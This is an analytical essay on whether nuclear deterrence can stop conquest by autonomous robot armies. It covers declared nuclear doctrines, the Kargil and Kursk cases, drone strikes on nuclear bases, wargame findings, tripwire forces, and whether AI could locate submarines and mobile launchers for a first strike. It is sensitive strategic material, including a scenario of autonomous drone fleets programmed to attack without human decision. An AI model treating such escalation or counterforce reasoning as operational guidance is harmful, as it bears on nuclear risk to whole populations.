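Schelling argued that a defender facing a small attack can threaten to begin something that neither side fully controls. This was his reply to the standard objection that nobody would deliberately start a nuclear war over a valley, and it underlies the "balance of nerves" described earlier. He compared the situation to two climbers roped together near a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since the rope would pull both over. But a climber who moves onto slippery ground makes a fall more likely, and the other may give way to end the danger.

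In a war, such an accident could happen in several ways. A commander who has lost contact with the capital might fire a nuclear weapon without permission, a leader might mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one, or an attack on an ordinary airfield might destroy nuclear bombers parked there. *Threading the Needle* explains that these dangers grow as fighting becomes larger and longer. Some states increase them on purpose. Pakistan's posture, for example, calls for moving nuclear weapons into the field early in a crisis and giving lower-level commanders more authority over them, which makes even a careful attack riskier.

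Suppose each week of fighting over the borderland carries a 2 percent chance of nuclear war. Over three weeks, the chance is nearly 6 percent. If the attacker would lose 100 in a nuclear war and gain 5 from the borderland, its expected loss of nearly 6 is greater than its gain, even though neither government has decided to use nuclear weapons. An attacker who expects the fighting to last that long should not start it.

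This reply saves much of the argument, but only if there is a fight. After a successful fait accompli, the attacker can hold the land without fighting, so the defender has to choose to start the dangerous process, and it then faces the same 2 percent chance of disaster each week. If the defender cares less about the land than about avoiding that risk, it will probably stop first.

One solution is to station soldiers in an attacker's path beforehand, as a force strategists call a tripwire. American troops in West Berlin could not have defeated the Soviet army, but their deaths would have made it very hard for the United States to stay out. Altman thinks tripwires are often the best protection against a fait accompli, and warns that a clear public promise to respond does not always prevent one. A tripwire works less well if the attackers can go around it, and the danger may also grow more slowly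 if the attacker loses only machines.

### What governments have declared

Official policies give some guidance on which losses might bring a nuclear response, but they differ greatly. Two appear to rule out nuclear retaliation for a purely conventional conquest.

| State | Declared policy | Could it cover a conventional seizure of land? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | May respond to a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty or territorial integrity | Yes, if the threat is "critical" |
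| Pakistan | No full published doctrine, but a senior general has described red lines | Yes, if India takes a large part of the country |
| France | Would inflict unacceptable damage on a state that threatens its vital interests | Yes, but the limits are deliberately vague |
| United Kingdom | Only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of NATO allies | Yes, but the limits are deliberately vague |
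| United States | Only in extreme circumstances, to defend its own vital interests or those of allies and partners (2022 policy) | Yes, but the limits are vague |
| North Korea | A 2022 law allows first use, including when an attack threatens the leadership or the state's existence | Yes, if the attack is serious enough |
| India | No first use, with an exception for major chemical or biological attacks | No |
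| China | No first use at any time or under any circumstances | No |
| Israel | None, since it does not acknowledge having the weapons | Unknown |

Russia has published one of the most detailed policies, the Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), which President Vladimir Putin approved on 19 November. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*, the 2020 version allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened "the very existence of the state". The new version requires only that the attack pose a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus. On paper, this lowers the threshold from a threat to the country's survival to the loss of part of its territory. The document does not define "critical", and it lists uncertainty about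 the scale, time and place of nuclear use as a principle.

Two other conditions in the Russian text are relevant to autonomous warfare. Russia may consider nuclear use if it has reliable information that a massed air attack, which can consist of drones, has been launched and has crossed its border. It may also do so if an attack on important state or military sites would disrupt its nuclear forces' ability to respond. The massed-attack condition covers only things that fly, so an army of ground robots would have to count as a critical threat to Russian territory to meet the conditions for nuclear use. But the document lists an opponent's unmanned combat vehicles among the dangers that nuclear deterrence is meant to counter.

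All these conditions permit nuclear use without requiring it. By Russia's own count, Ukraine sent 337 drones across the border in a single night in March 2025, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, an analysis from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, interprets the new doctrine largely as an attempt to frighten NATO governments out of helping Ukraine. It also regards the doctrine as a sign that Russia's conventional forces have weakened. Such weakness would be a reason to take the doctrine more seriously in the case of AI-enabled conquest, because a state that can't win a conventional war has fewer alternatives to nuclear weapons.

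Of the nuclear states, Pakistan has linked nuclear use to the loss of territory most clearly. In an interview published in 2002, Khalid Kidwai, the general who then ran its nuclear planning staff, described four red lines for India: conquering a large part of Pakistan, destroying a large part of its army or air force, strangling its economy, or destabilising the country politically. Kidwai did not say how much land was "a large part". Pakistan has since developed the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres that could carry a small nuclear warhead against an advancing army. Pakistan presumably wants India to believe that its threshold for nuclear use is fairly low.

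India's cabinet promised in January 2003 to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or forces, with an exception for chemical and biological attacks. China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. Taken literally, these promises rule out nuclear retaliation for a robot invasion, however much land the invader took. An attacker could not safely rely on them completely. India's defence minister said in 2019 that the future of the policy would depend on circumstances, and a government could quickly abandon such a promise if its country was about to cease to exist. But the promises make it harder for either state to deter small seizures, since each has said it would not use nuclear weapons over them.

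Successive French governments have chosen not to define the limits of the vital interests that the country's nuclear weapons protect. Evidence to the French National Assembly describes earlier presidential speeches that linked those interests to France's sovereignty, territory and population. In *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, an official brochure from the Ministry for the Armed Forces, the government promises damage out of all proportion to anything an aggressor could gain. Only the president can order a nuclear strike.

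France also has an option between doing nothing and destroying cities. President Emmanuel Macron confirmed in March 2026 that France might use a single nuclear weapon, once only, to warn an enemy that it had crossed a critical line (Barone, 2026, *More warheads, less transparency*). Such a warning is a more believable threat than immediately attacking the enemy's cities, so it could help deter somewhat smaller losses of territory. France still does not expect it to deter every such loss. In the French Ministry for the Armed Forces' *Time for Strategic Clarity*, the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, says the country needs conventional weapons that give it options below the nuclear threshold.

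### Kargil and Kursk

In the past three decades, two nuclear-armed states have had foreign soldiers occupy land they considered their own. In both cases, the land was a small part of the country, and the state eventually recovered it with conventional forces.

In February and March 1999, Pakistani troops secretly occupied empty mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. By May, they were 8 to 12 kilometres inside Indian-administered territory, overlooking the highway that supplied Indian troops further north. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons the year before, and analysts estimate that each had about eight warheads. Scholars disagree about whether those tests encouraged the operation. Pakistan seems to have expected that India could not retake such high ground, would not widen the war, and would have to accept a settlement once foreign governments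 intervened.

India responded with infantry attacks up the mountains. It added air strikes from late May but forbade its aircraft to cross the line. According to V. P. Malik, then India's army chief, the country came closest to widening the war when its first assault on Tololing, an important ridge, failed. Indian troops had taken the ridge by 20 June and captured another key position, Tiger Hill, on 4 July. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington and agreed the same day to withdraw.

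India had little reason to consider nuclear weapons because it could win without them. *Threading the Needle* cites one analyst's judgement that, if the assault on Tololing had failed for good, India would have had to either accept the loss or risk nuclear war by escalating. A country facing a far superior robot army could have to make that choice from the first day.

*Escalation Without Nuclear War*, in The National Interest, describes several short raids into Russia that groups of Russian dissidents serving with Ukraine had made since 2023. On 6 August 2024 Ukraine sent regular brigades into Russia's Kursk region, where they stayed longer and took much more land, controlling about 500 square miles within four weeks. *Kursk Offensive Marks First Time A Nuclear Power Territorially Invaded* (Low, 2024) relays a Wall Street Journal report that this was the first time another country had invaded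 and occupied a declared nuclear power. That is true only if one excludes Kargil, because Kashmir is disputed, and the Falklands, because they are far from Britain.

Russia responded with conventional forces, later helped by North Korean soldiers. In March 2025 it retook Sudzha, the main town Ukraine had captured. Ukrainian troops were still in Kursk when Putin approved the new nuclear policy in November 2024, which allows nuclear use against threats to territorial integrity. They held Russian land for almost four months under that policy, so Russia evidently did not regard the occupation as a critical threat.

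The Journal's report suggests one possible reason: Russia did not see Kursk as strategically vital. The occupied area was less than a hundredth of one percent of the country, and Ukraine had no realistic way of advancing to Moscow. Russia could also wait, since it was likely to recover the land eventually. A nuclear strike there would have contaminated its own soil and angered China, whose support it needed. These reasons would all be weaker if an invader were taking one region after another and Russia's army could not stop it.

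### Attacks on nuclear bases

Two attacks in 2025 tested a different kind of red line, because they hit places connected with nuclear weapons. Neither attacker took any land.

*The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), by the former American arms control negotiator Rose Gottemoeller, describes Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025. Ukrainian agents hid small drones in cargo trucks near the bases, some of which were thousands of kilometres from Ukraine, and used Russia's mobile phone network to launch them. By Ukraine's count, the attack damaged 41 aircraft in total, destroying at least ten bombers and hitting some aircraft that Russia used for nuclear command. Russia had threatened that attacks on such forces could bring a nuclear response, but in return it attacked Kyiv with 400 drones and 40 missiles and made no new nuclear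 threats.

Gottemoeller concludes that Ukraine called Russia's bluff. That is probably right about Russia's broad warning, but its detailed policy allows another explanation. The relevant condition is that an attack would disrupt Russia's nuclear response, and losing some bombers left its missile silos, mobile launchers and submarines untouched. The drones also took off inside Russia, so no massed attack crossed the border. Russia's ability to retaliate was largely intact, so it had little reason to start a nuclear war. The case does not show how Russia would react if an attacker were destroying its missile submarines one after another.

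The fighting between India and Pakistan the month before began after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India fired missiles at what it called terrorist camps in Pakistan, and the two countries then exchanged drone and missile attacks for several days. India's targets included bases that probably have nuclear roles, and Pakistan responded with conventional strikes on Indian military sites. They agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May.

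India had not sent an army across the border or destroyed a large part of Pakistan's forces, so it had not clearly crossed any of Kidwai's red lines. Foreign pressure also helped. The United States stepped in to broker the ceasefire, and China claims to have contributed. Gottemoeller argues that fear of nuclear war brings outside powers in quickly, and so helps end fighting it did not prevent. Sood (2026), in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, expects this pattern to continue. Neither country is likely to start an all-out war to change the border, but another terrorist attack could lead to strikes and then escalation.

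### Whether deterrence is weakening

Gottemoeller concludes from these attacks that nuclear deterrence is not working as governments expected. States and armed groups increasingly hit nuclear powers with conventional weapons. Iran has fired missiles at Israeli cities, and in March 2026 it targeted the reactor at Dimona, where Israel makes plutonium. Almost anyone can now make such attacks with cheap, accurate drones, while leaders remain very reluctant to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which has lasted since 1945. Gottemoeller therefore wants nuclear powers to rely more on denial, with better defences around their bases, and less on threats they are unlikely to carry out. Park (2026), in *Nuclear Opportunism and the Strategic Ceiling*, also sees the conflicts of 2025 as a sign that the threshold for conventional war has fallen.

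Others see restraint in the same period. D'Ambruoso (2023), in *The restraining effect of nuclear deterrence*, points out that Russia did not openly attack the NATO countries that were arming Ukraine, even though their help was doing its army enormous damage. NATO did not send troops to fight Russia. Neither side could be sure that a small war between them would stay small, and D'Ambruoso argues that this uncertainty was enough to restrain them both. Gottemoeller accepts this point and writes that the traditional theory still holds between Russia and NATO.

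Gottemoeller and D'Ambruoso therefore disagree less than they seem to. Gottemoeller's examples are mostly raids and bombardments, and the main exception on land, the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, was not a state's attempt to annex the country. D'Ambruoso writes mainly about wars between great powers. Nuclear weapons have quite possibly become worse at preventing drone strikes but remained as good as ever at preventing conquest.

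The most useful evidence comes from wars that non-nuclear states fought against nuclear ones. Avey (2019), in *Tempting Fate*, counts sixteen of them between 1945 and 2010, compared with nineteen wars between states without nuclear weapons. Non-nuclear states often started the conflict. Avey argues that they took the nuclear danger seriously and tried to avoid a nuclear response by limiting the threat they posed. When Egypt attacked Israeli forces in the Sinai in 1973, for example, it did not plan to advance deep into the peninsula, and it tried to tell Israel so through back channels. War on the Rocks' *Lessons from Conflicts Between Nuclear and Non-Nuclear States* questions whether Israel could have known Egypt's aims were limited when the attack began, which makes it less certain that Egypt's restraint explains why Israel did not use nuclear weapons.

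Avey's argument implies that attacking a nuclear power is fairly safe for a weak country, which can't do fatal damage, but much riskier for a strong one, which the defender may be unable to stop without nuclear weapons. Ukraine could take territory in Kursk partly because it was weaker than Russia. If a country with an unbeatable robot army had crossed the same border, Russia might well have reacted differently, even before losing 500 square miles.

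According to Gottemoeller, Putin evidently came close in autumn 2022 to using tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, to prevent the rout of Russian troops in south-eastern Ukraine. Advice from Russian generals and pressure from China and India seem to have stopped him. The danger was greatest when Russia's conventional army was failing, even though the land at stake was not part of Russia under international law. The evidence for how close Putin came is uncertain, but the episode suggests that conventional weakness can make a nuclear response more likely.

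The attackers in Avey's study had no nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China, the most likely builders of a robot army, have many. A defender that used nuclear weapons against either country would have to expect nuclear retaliation. That risk makes the defender less likely to use them over a small loss, as *Threading the Needle* predicts, but it matters less when the alternative is losing everything.

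A nuclear arsenal may also change how much a small loss of territory matters. *Nuclear weapons and territorial disputes* (2026), which studies Israel and South Africa, argues that nuclear-armed states can give up land because they no longer need it as a buffer. It argues that they do so only if their arsenal is well developed and domestic politics allow it, and that otherwise they tighten their hold on disputed areas. The theory is about states that choose to compromise, and a government may respond very differently to having land seized. But if the theory is right, a mature nuclear power might tolerate the loss of a remote valley partly because its missiles make the valley less important to its safety.

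### The loss of a whole country

No nuclear-armed state has ever faced an invasion that was likely to conquer it. This is consistent with deterrence working, but also with nobody trying. Attempts to conquer entire countries have been rare since 1945, even against countries without nuclear weapons. Several nuclear powers would also be hard to conquer anyway because they are very large, have strong armies or are protected by oceans. As Chyba (2025) notes in *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, Russia still has not conquered Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons. A country's survival therefore doesn't prove that nuclear weapons saved it.

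History is therefore a poor guide to the value of w in the large invasion, so the 90 percent in the example comes from reasoning about motives. A government about to lose its whole country has little left to protect by holding back, and has probably run out of conventional options. But a nuclear strike might not recover the land, and enemy retaliation could kill the people the government wanted to save. Some leaders might prefer exile or surrender. That choice would be harder if the invader meant to expel or kill the population, because surrender would not protect them.

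The attacker could also take a whole country in pieces. A vague threshold can then help the defender. Suppose the attacker divides the country into ten equal parts and is sure that the defender will respond with nuclear weapons by the tenth, but considers each part equally likely to be the one that triggers the response. Taking the first part then carries a 10 percent risk. If the defender does not retaliate, the risk rises with each further part, to 20 percent for the sixth, 50 percent for the ninth and 100 percent for the tenth. If retaliation would do the attacker 100 units of harm, even the first part would have to be worth more than 10 units to justify taking it.

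The result depends heavily on the attacker being certain that the defender has a limit. If the attacker instead thinks there is an even chance that the defender will never use nuclear weapons, taking the first part carries a risk of only 5 percent. Each time the defender does nothing, the attacker becomes more confident that it will never respond, so the risk rises slowly, to about 7 percent for the sixth part and 9 percent for the tenth. A conqueror who valued each part at 10 would keep going to the end. A defender that does not respond to early losses can therefore encourage the attacker to test whether it would respond to the final one.

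## Whether attacks without soldiers change the response

Soldiers died on both sides at Kargil and in Kursk. An invader that sent only machines would have no deaths to explain at home, and if the defender also relied on machines, it could lose a whole district in a battle that killed nobody. This could change the chance of nuclear retaliation, but the two main arguments lead to opposite conclusions about whether retaliation would become more or less likely.

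### Cheaper fighting and faster fighting

One argument that machines weaken the nuclear threat is that they let a country attack without risking its soldiers' lives. A leader who would hesitate to send a thousand soldiers over a border might send a thousand robots, because a failure would mean only lost equipment. The victim's leaders would also be under less pressure to retaliate, since the public is less likely to demand revenge for destroyed robots than for dead soldiers. Attacks would become more frequent, and attackers would know that each one gave the victim less reason to risk a nuclear war.

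The opposing argument is that autonomous systems make escalation harder to control because they can detect, choose and fire on targets before officials can react. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* warns that shorter decision times leave less room to calm a crisis, and tentatively concludes that more automation and less human decision-making would make unintended escalation more likely. If so, an attacker could never be sure that the conflict would stay limited after a small seizure.

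Attacks without soldiers could lead to many clashes that risk few lives and little money, and a few that nobody can stop. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which governments promote drone warfare because it saves lives and money, then leave most of the command to AI. To look tough in negotiations, leaders program red lines into their fleets, which attack as soon as a rival crosses one. Reversing this later is technically difficult and would make leaders look weak to voters. The scenario is invented, so it isn't evidence, but it is plausible.

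The speed of autonomous combat deters an attacker only if the attacker believes it raises the risk of nuclear war. Suppose a border district is worth 3 to the attacker, which would lose 100 in a nuclear war. If it believes a clash between machines has a 5 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, its expected loss is 5 and it does not attack. If it believes the chance is 1 percent, its expected loss is only 1 and it attacks. If the true chance is 5 percent, speed has then made nuclear war more likely without protecting the district.

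A fast clash between robot forces would not necessarily lead to nuclear war. If people still controlled nuclear launches, the two forces could destroy each other in an hour without anyone launching a nuclear missile. The danger of nuclear war is greatest if the machines hit something connected with nuclear forces before anyone can call them off.

### What the wargames found

The best-known evidence that people react less strongly to losing machines than to losing people comes from a set of wargames, in which players work through an imaginary conflict. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team acted as American military planners and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams learned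 that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it had a crew of four, all of whom had died.

All three teams that had lost a crew recommended a military strike, and two of them also wanted to send forces into the hostile country to recover the bodies. None of the four drone teams recommended a strike. They preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force.

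Seven games are too few for statistics, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers using a similar scenario. They chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. *Proliferated Drones*, an older survey of the American public by the think tank Center for a New American Security, found the same pattern. Only 23 percent of respondents said they would shoot down an enemy aircraft after losing a drone, compared with 64 percent after losing a crewed aircraft.

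Real incidents look similar. Lin-Greenberg notes that Russia publicly ignored it when Turkey destroyed a Russian drone in October 2015. But when Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. After Iran destroyed a $130 million U.S. Navy drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack.

These studies were done before ground robots fought in large numbers in Ukraine. The players had lost one machine in an ally's airspace, and none had to decide what to do about machines that had taken part of their country. Their reactions are a reasonable guide to how a defender might feel about losing its border robots, or how an invader might feel if the defender destroyed some of the invader's robots. Even the drone teams worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks, and one threatened to use force next time.

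Later work mostly agrees, although much of it comes from the same scholar. In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Lin-Greenberg argues that drone attacks offend a country's honour less than other attacks and so provoke weaker responses. Such attacks are closer to an invasion by machines. In a February 2026 talk, which Vercesi (2026) describes in an account also titled *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg named two effects. A crisis is less likely to escalate when the losses are machines, but leaders also start more confrontations because they risk less. The result is more frequent conflict, usually at a lower intensity. But the drones in this research had human operators, and Lin-Greenberg says in MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* that the effect of greater autonomy is still an open question.

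The main experimental evidence on speed is also old. It comes from *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, an exploratory 2020 RAND study that included a wargame with AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their machines had in order to show resolve, a tactic similar to the brinkmanship Schelling described. The researchers expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially an opponent's attempts to de-escalate. One game can show that unintended escalation is possible, but it provides almost no evidence about how often it would happen.

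In a later experiment, in early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran crisis games that randomly varied how much AI a rival great power had. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, this had no observable effect on the players' strategy, and they still tried to combine diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools. The experiment tested a rival's general use of AI, so it doesn't contradict Lin-Greenberg's results on lost machines or RAND's on speed. But it is some evidence against the idea that leaders would become bolder or more cautious simply because the other side had better AI.

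### Whether tripwires work

If deaths make retaliation more likely, a defender might want to station soldiers in the attacker's way as a tripwire. Schelling expected that killing the 7,000 American soldiers in West Berlin would commit Washington to a wider fight.

The evidence that tripwire forces deter attacks is weaker than their reputation suggests. *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) points out that neither Stalin nor Khrushchev seems to have planned to invade West Berlin, so the garrison there may have had nothing to deter. American deaths have also often not led to a wider war. The United States eventually withdrew after losing peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993. President Franklin Roosevelt ordered no retaliation after attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 people in October 1941.

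An attacker may also finish before the outrage has any effect. By the time reinforcements arrive, it may have dug in on ground that could not be retaken without many more deaths. *The Truth About Tripwires* therefore favours forces large enough to affect the fighting. It argues that a substantial American force deterred North Korea from invading the South in 1949, while the small one there in 1950 did not.

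Surveys support some of this scepticism. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) presented Americans with imaginary attacks on their troops overseas and found that support for escalation rose only modestly. The rise apparently came more from a desire for revenge than from concern about the country's reputation. *The tripwire effect* (2023) also used survey experiments and found that the effect is at best far weaker than many analysts assume.

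This seems to conflict with Lin-Greenberg's wargames, in which four deaths were enough for every team to recommend a strike. But those teams planned limited attacks, such as hitting a single missile site, and most still worried about escalation. A few deaths may be enough to provoke a small conventional strike but not a major war, let alone a nuclear one. If so, replacing soldiers with robots would make minor retaliation much less likely but have a smaller effect on the nuclear threat, because a few dead soldiers were unlikely to lead to nuclear war anyway.

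The surveys are also about troops abroad. People may react more strongly when an invader kills their own neighbours, and the residents of a border region already act as a kind of tripwire.

### Whether robots could replace the soldiers

NATO is already planning to use machines as its first line of defense against Russia. In January 2026 General Thomas Lowin, a senior NATO officer, described an "automated zone" along the alliance's borders with Russia that would not rely on human ground forces. Sensors would detect an invader and activate drones and other semi-autonomous weapons, though troops would still be stationed in the region (Arab News' *NATO wants ‘automated’ defenses along borders with Russia*). By May General Chris Donahue, the commander of the US Army in Europe, said that the wider plan had moved beyond presentation slides and that equipment was being put in the field (C4ISRNET's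 *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around autonomous zone*, 2026).

Robots cannot be a tripwire in Schelling's sense, because destroying them leaves no deaths to avenge. They could still provide deterrence by denial if there were enough of them to slow or stop an invader. They could also make it harder to pass off an attack as a mistake, because an invader could not plausibly claim to have destroyed 500 armed robots by accident.

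A government could try to recreate the commitment in software by programming its robots to strike back across the border automatically. An attacker who believed the robots would do this would be more certain of a response. But a software setting is harder for an attacker to see than a battalion of soldiers, and the defender might switch it off in a crisis. Automatic counterattacks would also bring back the danger of a clash that moves too fast for anyone to stop.

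RAND's wargame gave mixed evidence on replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones. The study concludes that crewed systems may be better for deterrence, but that replacing them may not look like a weaker commitment to defend an ally. Uncrewed forces might therefore reassure an ally while deterring the enemy less.

Sending more soldiers may not deter an attack if they are easy to find. Stijnman (2026), a Dutch army officer, argues in *Visibility, Vulnerability, and First-Mover Incentives* that drones and sensors have made NATO's forces in the Baltic states easy to locate. In Ukraine, the time between spotting a target and striking it has fallen from days to minutes. A visible battlegroup of 1,000 to 1,500 troops may therefore tempt Russia to strike first, and Stijnman thinks even the planned brigades of 3,000 to 5,000 would be too small to hold the ground. Stijnman recommends dispersed systems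 that are hard to detect and a limited but credible human presence. That seems sensible even if tripwires are overrated, because the machines could do much of the fighting and the attacker would still be unsure how a government would react to its soldiers' deaths.

### Harm that crosses no clear line

Autonomous weapons could also do great damage without giving the victim an obvious moment to respond. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), argues that fast, numerous weapons such as small AI-guided drones may let militaries, and perhaps private groups, cause havoc in many ways without obviously crossing a nuclear red line. A swarm might close a region's roads one week and cut its electricity the next, until life there became impossible without any single event that looked like an invasion.

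An attacker that stays below the red line may only delay a confrontation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect that victims may eventually threaten or use military force to stop such attacks, which would substantially increase the risk of nuclear escalation.

They offer this as a possibility and don't test it on a case, but an incident in September 2025 shows how the ambiguity can work on a small scale. NATO jets shot down Russian drones that had entered Polish airspace. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs in *Americans Support Using US Troops Defend Poland* (2025), the foreign ministers of Poland, Lithuania and Ukraine called the incursion deliberate, while President Trump suggested that it could have been a mistake. With no pilot to question, a government that doesn't want to respond can more easily call an attack an accident. That excuse would be harder to believe once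 ground robots had occupied a town and stayed there.

### A border district emptied without a death

Suppose a border district has 40,000 inhabitants. One night several thousand robots cross the border, disable the defender's machines and surround the towns. They cut off the water and block every road but one, and the invader tells residents over loudspeakers that they have two days to leave by it. The robots never fire at a person. On the third day the district is empty, and the invader announces that it wants nothing more.

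An attacker could not be sure that nobody would die. Hospital patients might die on the road, and some residents would probably shoot at the robots. But if nobody died, the wargames suggest that the defender's leaders would be less angry than after a massacre and find it easier to avoid a violent response.

They would still have lost much more than a Predator. Forty thousand homeless citizens would keep the loss in the news and press the government to get their homes back. People can also support a war over territory before any of their own soldiers have been killed. In the Chicago Council's July 2025 survey, about six in ten Americans favoured using US troops if Russia invaded an ally such as Poland or one of the Baltic states. A conventional counterattack therefore seems likely, especially if the defender has its own robots to send.

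A nuclear response is much less likely when an attack kills nobody, because a leader would have to consider killing perhaps hundreds of thousands of people, and risking as many deaths at home, to answer it. But none of the declared policies described earlier depends on how many people an attack kills, so under those policies an expulsion without deaths counts about as much as a bloody one.

Under the deterrence condition, this reluctance helps an attacker most where the nuclear threat is already weak. Suppose the attacker would put the chance of nuclear retaliation at 5 percent if its robots killed many residents, but at 2 percent if they killed none. With the other numbers as in the earlier examples, its expected loss falls from 4.05 to 1.62. If the district is worth 3 to the attacker, avoiding deaths makes the attack worthwhile. For the invasion of a whole country, halving the chance of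 retaliation from 90 to 45 percent still leaves an expected loss of about 36 against a gain of 5. However, an attacker could repeat bloodless attacks one district at a time.

With the district empty, the defender could also use a small nuclear weapon against the robots without killing its own citizens or many of the attacker's. A leader might find that easier to order than the destruction of a city, so the chance of some nuclear response could rise. But the attacker would lose only replaceable machines, and the defender would contaminate land it wanted back. Such a strike would deter mainly through fear of what might follow, much like the single warning shot in French policy.

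## Whether retaliatory forces would survive an AI-equipped attacker

Every nuclear response considered so far, from a single warning shot to the destruction of cities, requires the defender to have weapons it can still fire. An attacker with much better AI might try to destroy those weapons before sending robots across the border. Strategists call an attack on an opponent's nuclear weapons a counterforce attack, and one that destroys all of them before they can be used a "splendid first strike". A splendid first strike would reduce the term s in the deterrence condition to zero.

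In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner expects a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to be decisive even against nuclear weapons. He compares it to the American-led coalition's lead over Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is less certain. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the nuclear deterrent may still work against very powerful AI, but that the stakes are too high to rely on it.

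Few people dispute that a technological lead can win a conventional war, as it did in the Gulf War, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Destroying a nuclear arsenal is harder because near-total success may not be enough. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI can end a country's vulnerability to nuclear attack and so make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed state.

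### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and analysis to locate even the quietest now in service. AI could combine sonar recordings with data from magnetic sensors and satellite radar. Magnetic sensors detect the disturbance a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, and radar images can show the faint wakes that submarines sometimes leave on the surface. Each signal is weak, but software might recognise a submarine from several together.

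Winter-Levy thinks AI could help an attacker find submarines but doubts it would help enough. A navy would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and only low-frequency sounds travel far, but the ocean distorts them. Shipping is making the sea noisier while submarines, which are already so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other, are getting quieter. An attacker could add underwater drones, but most have short endurance and can't communicate far without revealing themselves.

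Pimpale expects AI research to overcome some of these limits. Satellites would reveal a submarine's position only for a while, so underwater drones would have to follow it from there. The drones' main weakness today is that they struggle to operate without human help, which AI might well fix.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, shows how badly faster research could upset military planning. If AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030, the following decade would bring roughly a century of progress at the old rate. By 2040, the United States would not yet have deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines, but sensing technology would already be fifty years beyond what planners had expected at the end of that submarine's life.

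The tenfold figure is an assumption, and the paper doesn't predict dates, but it describes one possible way AI could help an attacker find submarines. Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, can be used to make extremely sensitive magnetic sensors, but they must be kept very cold. AI might discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, though nobody had confirmed such a discovery when the paper appeared in February 2026. Even then, an attacker would have to build the sensors and spread them across the oceans, and faster research could also help the defender make its submarines harder to detect.

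The defender has cheaper options too. It can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China can keep their submarines close to home, where their forces can protect them. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who has studied these moves and countermoves and expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

The size of the ocean does not by itself make submarines safe. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Even so, the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

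Mobile launchers are probably easier for AI to find. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training recognition software. An attacker that knew only a launcher's approximate position could bombard the surrounding area with nuclear warheads, so software that narrowed the search area would also reduce the number of warheads needed.

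The defender can respond with netting over roads, dummy launchers and faster trucks. In a crisis, it could also attack the attacker's satellites. Most of these measures need no advanced AI, so a country far behind in AI can still use them. AI may also help the defender hide. Perry World House, describing Geist's view, calls it a "fog of war machine".

Submarines and mobile launchers are most vulnerable in peacetime, when many of them are not hidden. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and that most states keep only some of their submarines at sea. An attacker would therefore have far fewer hidden targets to find in a surprise attack than in an attack during a crisis. A worried government can send more of its forces out on patrol, but that is expensive, and a rival may mistake it for preparation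 for war.

### The odds against four submarines

Suppose a defender has four missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding each one. This sounds like near-certain success. If the four searches are independent, however, the chance of finding all four is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66

At least one submarine therefore escapes about a third of the time, possibly with 200 warheads. To have a 99 percent chance of finding all four, the attacker would need a 99.75 percent chance of finding each. It would also have to destroy them all at nearly the same moment.

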